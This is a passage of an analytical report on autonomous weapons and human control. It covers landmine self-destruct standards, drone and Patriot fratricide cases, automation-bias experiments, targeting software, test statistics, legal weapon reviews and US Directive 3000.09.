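Israel proposed forbidding only changes that would violate IHL, because lawful updates could be made within constraints people had set in advance. This would let a weapon adapt when its operator could not be reached. But judging whether a particular change would violate the law raises all the difficulties of the ethical governor, while an engineer can test whether software is able to move a boundary at all. A United Nations transcript records that Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that autonomous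 functions remain permissible within parameters a human has already authorised. On that reading, the ban has little effect if the original authorisation is very broad.

### How self-destructing mines performed

Armies have decades of experience with time limits on landmines. A mine's target profile may be just pressure on a plate or a pull on a wire, and anything that matches it can set off an ordinary mine long after the war has ended.

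The CCW's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery. Manufacturers must design these mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, for example by running down an essential battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days. For 10,000 mines, the standard allows:

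mines that fail to self-destruct within 30 days = 10,000 × 10% = 1,000

mines that still function after 120 days = 10,000 × 0.1% = 10

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them. A manufacturer can meet the standard even if many of the 1,000 stay live for up to another 90 days. The disabled mines still contain explosives that someone has to clear.

The same standard applies to anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand, unless the army fences, marks and watches the area. If enemy action forces the army out, the protocol suspends those duties until it can carry them out again. The mines may then be unguarded, though a timer inside them would have kept running. The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise only "to the extent feasible".

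The best-documented test of self-destructing mines in war predates the standard. In 2002 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how American mines had performed in the 1991 Gulf War. US forces reported using about 118,000 of them, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the failure rate at 0.01%, and its mine office said tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground had left no live ones. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 of the mines used in the war should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported finding 1,977.

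The 1,977 mines counted were about 165 times the expected number, but only 1.7% of the mines used, well below the 10% that states later allowed. The true share was probably higher, since the count covered a single sector. Nobody established how many of the 1,977 still functioned, so it is unclear whether the mines would have met the 120-day limit, which would have allowed about 118 to keep working. The contractor's staff treated them all as dangerous. Some staff described explosions more than a year after the war that had no visible trigger, which they attributed to American mines.

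The Department of Defense objected that the audit had confused landmines with other unexploded weapons and so implied too high a failure rate. It had grounds to question the contractor's figures, which included 746 failed RAAM anti-tank mines although US forces reported firing only 432. But the department offered no count of its own, and its project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and found the recording thorough and accurate.

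Other American figures also cast doubt on the 0.01% claim. A 1998 Army manual put the rate of failure to self-destruct at 2% to 5%. A 2000 Army study found failure rates above 7% for RAAM mines with short timers and above 10% for those with long timers. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but the reported failures included only one dud that could still explode. Human Rights Watch cites a much higher rate of hazardous duds, 40% for one system's anti-personnel mines, but its source is a trade article about court documents.

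A mine that passes its tests on a proving ground may land on its edge on a hillside or sink into snow, and Army manuals warn that mines become less reliable in such places. A loitering munition would face different conditions, such as icing, a hard landing or months in a damp store. Its buyer should therefore find out how often the self-destruct mechanism fails in realistic conditions, rather than rely on the manufacturer's best test result. A loitering munition has the advantage over a mine that it usually falls when its battery runs down and can then no longer search for victims.

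Poor records also undermined the time limits. According to an Army report that the GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines without reporting or recording them. Ground units later drove through the minefields without knowing they existed. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to tell nearby units where it will search and when it will stop, or they may walk into its search area.

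### When a stop order cannot arrive

A time limit works like a stop order that the commander gives in advance. Recall lets the commander stop the weapon earlier after learning something new, such as that a column of refugees has entered the search area. But recall is often impossible in the places where armies most want autonomous weapons, because the order has to arrive by radio and jamming has cut the link there.

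The problem is slightly less severe than it sounds, because a stop order can be a very short coded message, while remote control usually needs continuous video. A link too poor for an operator to choose targets may therefore still carry a stop order. A designer can make this more likely by repeating the message over several minutes and on several frequencies.

Even with a perfect link, an operator cannot stop an attack in the last moments before impact. A munition diving at 100 metres a second from 500 metres away will hit in five seconds. If the operator takes two seconds to react and the message takes one second to arrive and take effect, the munition has 200 metres left in which to turn away. Finland told the UN talks that every weapon has a point of no return for a human operator, but that software on board can abort an attack at any point. The software can react faster than an operator,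 but it still has to detect a reason to abort, such as a bus near the target, while the munition has room to turn.

The United States said that neutralising a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible, and it wanted the text to require these measures only to the extent feasible. Pakistan objected to treating a commander's diligence as equivalent to the ability to stop a weapon. A commander may study the maps, check the weather and choose a quiet hour, and still be unable to recall the weapon. A rule that requires only care would permit that launch, but a rule that requires a working means of recall would forbid it, and so would rule out some weapons in places with heavy jamming.

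Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails:

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The army may recover the weapon | It may get lost, or lead the enemy to the launch site |
| Land | The search ends quickly | Civilians or enemy troops may find a live warhead |
| Self-deactivate | The weapon needs no navigation | It may fall on people, and the army loses it |
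| Continue | The enemy cannot stop the attack by jamming | Nobody can stop it if circumstances change |

An enemy with a jammer can defeat a weapon that uses any of the first three responses, so an army that faces heavy jamming has a strong reason to choose the fourth.

Existing drones respond differently to losing their signal. Many consumer drones fly back to their take-off point. China told the talks that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when disconnected. The Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb could continue on course, which is easier to justify because an operator had already picked the target. A munition that lost its signal while still looking for a target would select one with nobody able to intervene. Armies seldom publish these settings, so outsiders usually have to rely on manufacturers' claims or recovered wreckage.

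A permission that expires offers a compromise. Suppose the munition may search for only five minutes after its last contact with the commander. The link fails at minute 8, and refugees enter the area at minute 10. A munition that continues by default would endanger them for 20 minutes, until its time limit at minute 30. The expiring permission would end the search at minute 13, after three minutes of danger. A shorter permission would protect them better but waste more munitions during brief interruptions. The software would also have to reject forged permissions and replayed recordings of real ones, or an enemy could keep the weapon searching.

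### Guns that stay with the ship

For decades, armed forces have used autonomous guns that nobody can reliably stop mid-engagement. They have accepted this mainly because the guns are tightly limited in other ways. A Phalanx gun stays on its ship and can hit only things that come close, so its area limit does not depend on satellite navigation. It also fires mainly at missiles and aircraft.

If a ship's air-defence gun can reach 2 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses its range in less than seven seconds. Singapore argued at the UN talks that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in air defence in so short a time. Most human control comes earlier, when the crew decides where to sail and when to turn the gun on. Accidents have still happened with air defence systems, since friendly and civilian aircraft can also fly within range.

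A loitering munition can have equally tight limits, but they are easier to loosen. Moving a Phalanx gun's area of fire to a distant town would mean taking the ship there. A munition's boundary is a set of numbers that its owner can change in a minute.

The commander in the example might do this after losing sight of the tanks. Doubling the width of the small search area would quadruple its size and raise the number of other vehicles in it to about 64. If the tanks were still inside, 75% of flags would be correct, down from 92%. Tripling the width would raise the number of other vehicles to about 144 and reduce the share of correct flags to 57%. Each change might seem reasonable to a commander short of time, and nobody outside the army would see it.

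Timers like those on the Gulf War mines could make such changes harder. Soldiers could set those mines to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A manufacturer could offer 10, 20 or 30 minutes on a munition and put the timer in a sealed component with no setting above 30 minutes. The government that bought the weapon could still order a different component, but that would take longer than editing a file, involve more people and leave a purchase order as a record.

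## Human control of drones and other weapons

Mission limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make, but they don't catch individual mistakes. A person who has to approve each strike might catch one if they can see the target well enough and have time to look.

### Who decides what in a drone strike

A large armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras and the laser that guides its missiles. Many other people usually take part in a strike. Intelligence analysts or troops on the ground propose a target. The sensor operator keeps the camera on it while the crew, and analysts watching the same video elsewhere, try to confirm what it is and look for civilians. A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, decides whether to allow the strike. The pilot then releases the missile, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target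 until impact. If a child walks into view in the last seconds, the sensor operator may still be able to move the laser and steer the missile onto empty ground.

Several people can therefore stop a bad strike, but they can also all make the same mistake. In August 2021 the US military followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and then destroyed it with a drone's missile. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The people involved had enough time and video. The US Air Force's inspector general later blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new information to an existing belief.

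Small attack drones involve far fewer people. A pilot wearing video goggles may find, identify and hit a vehicle within minutes, perhaps with a commander watching on another screen.

If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot and software finishes the attack, the pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the strike. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If it loses the link 5 kilometres away, it flies for 200 seconds with nobody able to stop it, and by then a target vehicle may have driven into a market.

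The software may also lose sight of the marked vehicle behind a building and start following a similar one on the other side. The machine has then chosen the target, even if the manual leaves that choice to the pilot. A rule that relies on the pilot's choice should require the drone to abandon the attack if it loses the vehicle, unless it can confirm that it has found the same one again.

### One operator and ten munitions

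Someone who supervises many drones no longer searches for targets. The drones search, and the supervisor answers their requests. Suppose one operator has to approve every attack by ten munitions like the one in the invented example, each searching its own area with 200 vehicles. If all ten search for the full 30 minutes, the average results are:

flags = 10 × (3.8 tanks + 3.9 other vehicles) = 77

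time for each flag = 1,800 seconds ÷ 77 = about 23 seconds

The operator has 23 seconds to take in a new scene, decide whether the vehicle is a tank, look for civilians nearby and answer. The flags would not arrive evenly. If they came at random, about one minute in eight would bring five or more, leaving at most 12 seconds for each. Each munition can attack only once, so the pace would slow as they struck, and the operator would be busiest at the start.

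If the operator doesn't review a flagged target in time, munitions that need approval will miss the opportunity to strike it. But if they are set to attack unless the operator objects, they will strike without anyone having checked the target, with about an even chance of hitting something other than a tank.

Even when the operator answers every flag, the benefit depends mostly on how many wrong ones they reject. The approval rates in this table are invented:

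| Operator | Tanks approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved attacks that are on tanks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Hurried | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 81% |

The operator who approves everything adds nothing to the software, although the army could truthfully claim that a human had approved every strike.

### What makes control meaningful

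The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, raised this problem in 2013 when it demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people responsible would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person would have to start the attack deliberately, and someone would have to answer for the result. The hurried operator in the table starts the attack deliberately but lacks the time to use the information.

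The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018, with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and understands that others may justly hold them responsible.

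Suppose the commander wants to destroy tanks and spare everyone else. A munition that dives at a combine harvester fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour doesn't follow the commander's reasons. The tracing condition fails if the commander has heard only that the software mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks, and doesn't realise that about half the vehicles it flags won't be tanks. Adding someone to press a button would fix neither problem unless that person could recognise the harvester and understood the error rates.

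A weapon that nobody supervises during an attack could meet both conditions. For example, a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles in an empty sea does what its crew wants, and the captain who switches it on may understand it well. Many campaigners would still insist on a human decision for each attack. A weapon can also meet the two conditions to different degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify an error rate above which control is no longer meaningful.

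### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, destroyed two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. People had the authority to refuse each shot.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply, fired in what they believed was self-defence, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

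The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so the descending jet met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

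According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US military officials blamed the misidentification mainly on failed equipment in the aircraft, and investigators found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules of engagement. Even if that is true, repairing only the equipment would leave the broad criteria and the habit of trusting them in place.

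On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, also detected a "missile" and concluded that it was under attack. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. They killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The military took no disciplinary action.

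The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. During 30 days of fighting, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. As with the four tanks among 200 vehicles, a low error rate produced a high share of wrong attacks because real targets were rare.

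Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, and the Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Board recommended giving operators more control but did not propose that people take over every step.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a separate study of how the crews came to trust the machine so much. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. As engineers automated more of the work, the operators' job changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of drills. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes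 Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at a minute. The crew might have had time to query the track by radio in a minute, but hardly in ten seconds. Either way, they had little chance of discovering that the software's criteria were wrong. They could refuse to fire, but nobody had taught them when the system was likely to be wrong, so the tracing condition was barely met. Breaking Defense quotes a later paper in which Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

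### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The opposite error, "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's advice when there is good reason to take it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) attributes the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner to algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew rejected its output. Instructing operators to distrust the machine would therefore not have prevented every disaster.

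Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers, participants received advice from what the experimenters described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and trained in some rounds, and as still undergoing testing and training in others. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

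People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Participants also got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

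In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower partly because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

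The cadets and the public appeared equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44% and 45% of trials, but these figures probably exaggerate aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people each completed five easier rounds with a 45% chance of AI advice, which would produce about 1,580 trials with advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore seems to count people as rejecting advice when they were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.

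The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but the experiment can't establish that military training caused it. The cadets had better practice scores than the comparison group (77% against 52%), knew more about AI and took the test three years later. They were also students who had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. In an army, relying on such a description is useful only if it is true. In the experiment it was uninformative, because advisers described as well tested and those described as untested were equally likely to be wrong. Before the Gulf War, the Pentagon claimed that its mines failed 0.01% of the time, but in the war they failed more often.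 A crew given that figure could be well trained and still trust its mines too much.

Better software can make supervision harder. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At the very strict setting in the running example, 98% of flagged objects are tanks, so an operator might approve 49 correct flags before seeing a wrong one and would have little practice at rejecting flags. Neither aircraft experiment tested this, because ten rounds are too few for boredom to set in.

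### Software that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran

Much of the recent argument about human control concerns software that recommends targets but does not fire, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. The person reviewing its recommendations can still run short of time, like the operator with ten munitions.

Israel has used such software in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues name two programs, Gospel (also known as Habsora) and Lavender, which helped generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as militants and described Lavender as a database that helps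 analysts cross-reference intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues think the report that officers spent only seconds reviewing each name is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more time for each name might have changed little, because an officer who checked carefully against a low standard would still approve doubtful targets. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of how long the reviews took and how many names the reviewers rejected.

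In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Relying on Bloomberg's reporting, Kahn and colleagues write that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 probably moved information without checking it, but some must have noticed errors as they did so, and an army that removes such staff should find out which checks it has lost.

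The Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets by itself. An official told Bloomberg, in a statement carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not specify which decisions are critical. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The Bloomberg report does not establish that AI suggested the school as a target. Out-of-date intelligence or a missile that missed the base could also explain the strike.

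American doctrine may soon give humans a smaller role. According to the same report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The new text describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but the evidence from Patriot suggests that a warning will do little unless operators have the time and skill to act on it.

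### Control of the weapon or of its effects

During the 2026 UN talks, states considered wording that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to an automatic UN transcript, Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible when an air-defence crew has only seconds. Israel also wanted to avoid implying continuous supervision, arguing that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it.

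Later in the same session, the ICRC agreed with Singapore that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Singapore's example is therefore a good argument against requiring constant control of the weapon, but a crew and its commanders must still control what it hits.

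The Patriot inquiries support the ICRC's distinction. People could have prevented the Tornado's destruction well before the final minute by narrowing the system's criteria for identifying missiles, loading the missing codes, planning a safer route home or checking the aircraft's identification equipment after take-off. Each measure would have controlled the system's effects without requiring anyone to react faster. More control over the launch button would have helped only if the crew had known the display was likely to be wrong.

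Control of effects can still be a demanding standard. In the running example, a commander who sends an unsupervised munition into the area with 196 other vehicles can expect about half of such attacks to hit the wrong thing. That commander can predict the effects in general but cannot direct them at tanks. In the smaller area with 16 other vehicles, about 92% of flags are correct, so the commander has a much better claim to control. That claim weakens if many more vehicles enter the area after launch.

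States disagree about what the standard requires of them. The ICRC wants to ban the weapons that are hardest to control and, for the rest, require measures such as limits on targets, area and duration, with details that vary by case. Canada argued that the right measures depend on context and that states are not obliged to apply all of them. Bangladesh feared that allowing "indirect" control would reduce the human role to something remote or procedural. Its concern is reasonable, because a commander who signs a mission plan without understanding the error rates has only nominal control.

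### What helps the people in charge

There is less evidence for particular remedies than the number of recommendations suggests. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interfaces make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A label such as "tracked vehicle, 95% confidence" might therefore do more harm than good.

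An interface could instead show the operator the vehicle and reveal the software's label only after they have given their own answer, as the aircraft experiments did. It could also show a wider view and an earlier image from another sensor to check the label against. These steps take time, and an operator with 23 seconds for each flag may skip them.

Training looks promising, but the Army's experience after 2003 shows that it can easily fail, and that completing it is poor evidence that a crew can supervise a weapon. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise confusing scenarios with surprises. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. The test unit completed its training without reaching the required performance, according to Hawley, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft remained all too frequent. Army evaluators concluded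 that the new version demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

How an organisation uses a system matters as well as what the system can do. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, and finds that training, procedures and policies influence automation bias. It recommends a consistent approach to design, particularly for systems that an army expects to upgrade. Patriot's operators became supervisors through a series of upgrades, but no one redesigned their job.

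Adding people can relieve the time pressure. Five operators would have almost two minutes for each of the 77 flags. The Army tried something similar in the 2006 test, using a larger coordination centre because it no longer thought two people in a van should decide whether to fire. But a fourth group looking at the same false track would have done little to protect the F/A-18. Extra reviewers help most when they have a different source of information, such as a flight plan or a second camera.

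Mission limits can also give the operator more time to check each flag. If each munition searched the smaller area, with four tanks and 16 other vehicles, the ten munitions would raise about 41 flags, and one operator would have 44 seconds for each. Wrong flags would fall from 39 to about three. The operator would then have difficulty staying alert because nearly every flag would be correct.

Airports deal with that difficulty by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener notices. An army could do the same in exercises. It could mix 100 images of harvesters, lorries and excavators into a stream of tank images, show the operator a new image every 23 seconds for half an hour at a time, and count how many of the 100 the operator approves for attack. The fewer the operator approves, the more of the software's mistakes the operator is removing, and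 an operator who approves 95 is removing almost none.

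## Testing, legal review and responsibility

When an army tests an operator on 100 pictures of harvesters and lorries, it learns how the operator did on those pictures. Before it fields a weapon, it has to work out what such a result implies about performance on the thousands of vehicles the weapon will encounter later.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a control rule fails on some fraction p of the occasions when it matters. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be surprising if p were large, so statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

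(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for large n, p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the army can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the army needs about 4,700 in total to make the same claim. Fixing the fault changes the software, so a cautious tester would then start counting again from zero.

A drone that hit its target in all three attempts in Ukraine's September trial could still miss up to 63% of the time, based on the exact binomial formula at one-sided 95% confidence.

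The army also has to decide whether to count errors per vehicle or per flight. The munition in the invented example may examine 196 vehicles that are not tanks on one flight. If its software wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of them, about 18% of flights would include at least one wrong flag. To keep wrong flags to fewer than one flight in 1,000, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 vehicle in 196,000, and showing that would take about 588,000 examinations without an error. A manufacturer who advertises "99.9% reliable" could mean 99.9% of vehicles or 99.9% of flights.

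### Trials that resemble the war

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble combat. Three thousand pictures of the same 30 lorries are closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

American landmines show how trials that don't resemble combat can understate a weapon's failure rate. The Pentagon tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines without a failure, which put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 22,000. At that rate, no more than about five of the 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War should have stayed live. A contractor later found 1,977 of them in Kuwait. If only a tenth of those were still live, the true failure rate was at least 37 times the upper bound.

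An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions the testers left out. Suppose the enemy invents a decoy that always fools the software and uses it in 5% of missions. The weapon will then fail in at least 5% of missions, 50 times the 0.1% upper bound from 3,000 failure-free trials without decoys. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but they can't randomly sample tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

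Simulations can supply millions of cheap trials, but only of situations that programmers thought to include. Testers could also run the recognition software on drones that people are already flying, without letting it fire, and check what the vehicles it would target turned out to be. This would produce realistic evidence at little risk to civilians, but someone has to establish what each vehicle really was. The method also works best where radio links are good, and armies want autonomous weapons mostly for places where links are bad.

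Some rules need far fewer trials than others. Formal verification can check the logic of a geofence, so only the navigation and controls need flight testing. No comparable proof exists that a system will correctly identify a tank.

### Why updates reopen the question

A test result applies only to the software version tested. Retraining the recognition software to spot a new decoy can unintentionally change how it classifies tractors. A manufacturer who updated the software every week and wanted 3,000 fresh trials for each version would need 156,000 trials a year. Rerunning old recordings is cheaper and catches many new faults, but developers gradually adapt the software to those recordings, so each clean result is weaker evidence that the software will work on new scenes.

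Software that keeps learning in flight has no fixed version to test. Two munitions that were identical at launch may classify the same lorry differently 20 minutes later.

American policy requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and to check after each change that critical safety features still work. Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has also required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions in its software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer may spot an error in a few lines of code that control a timer, but would learn almost nothing from reading the millions of numbers inside a recognition program, so a retrained program still needs new trials.

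### Legal review of new weapons

An army that knows how often a weapon fails must still decide whether it can use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. The ICRC argues that every state needs to review its weapons, because a state cannot keep its other obligations without knowing what its weapons do. Article 36 of the protocol, which requires these reviews, sets no method, does not require states to publish the results, and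 gives no outside body the power to check them.

Reviewers normally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

When reviewers assess a rifle, they can examine the weapon itself and leave distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. The software in an autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's work, so reviewers have to predict how well it will perform. In the example, about half of the munition's flags are wrong in the large area, against 8% in the smaller one. A sensible reviewer would therefore approve it only with conditions, such as a maximum number of other vehicles in the search area, and the army would have to make sure that commanders knew and followed those conditions.

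Legal review also depends on testing. If the manufacturer tested the munition only in open country, a lawyer has no basis for approving its use in a town. Article 36 also doesn't specify how much retraining makes an approved weapon a new one.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the order, the military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth reissued the order in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

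Ten days may be enough to review a device that fires nets. For an automatic gun that must distinguish attack drones from light aircraft, the time needed depends on whether good test data already exist. Delay can also get people killed when drones are attacking a base. But having to justify a refusal in writing gives an official a reason to approve a doubtful system, and whoever decides whether a software update is "material" also decides whether the safety review is repeated.

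### Directive 3000.09 and the human in the loop

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, when choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", though people often claim it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the text, which sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human intervention.

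Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He also co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. The original definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to an "operator". The change makes no difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz attributed the new edition to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

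An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. They check the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

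- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attacks

The munition in the example would need senior review. Its target is defined as "tank", and the directive's glossary excludes even a particular model of tank from the term "specific target group". If the army required an operator to select each target and removed the autonomous mode, the munition would become semi-autonomous and exempt. Putting a human in the loop therefore avoids the senior review, which does not itself require one. Combatant commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption, which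 should stop a unit from quietly removing the operator.

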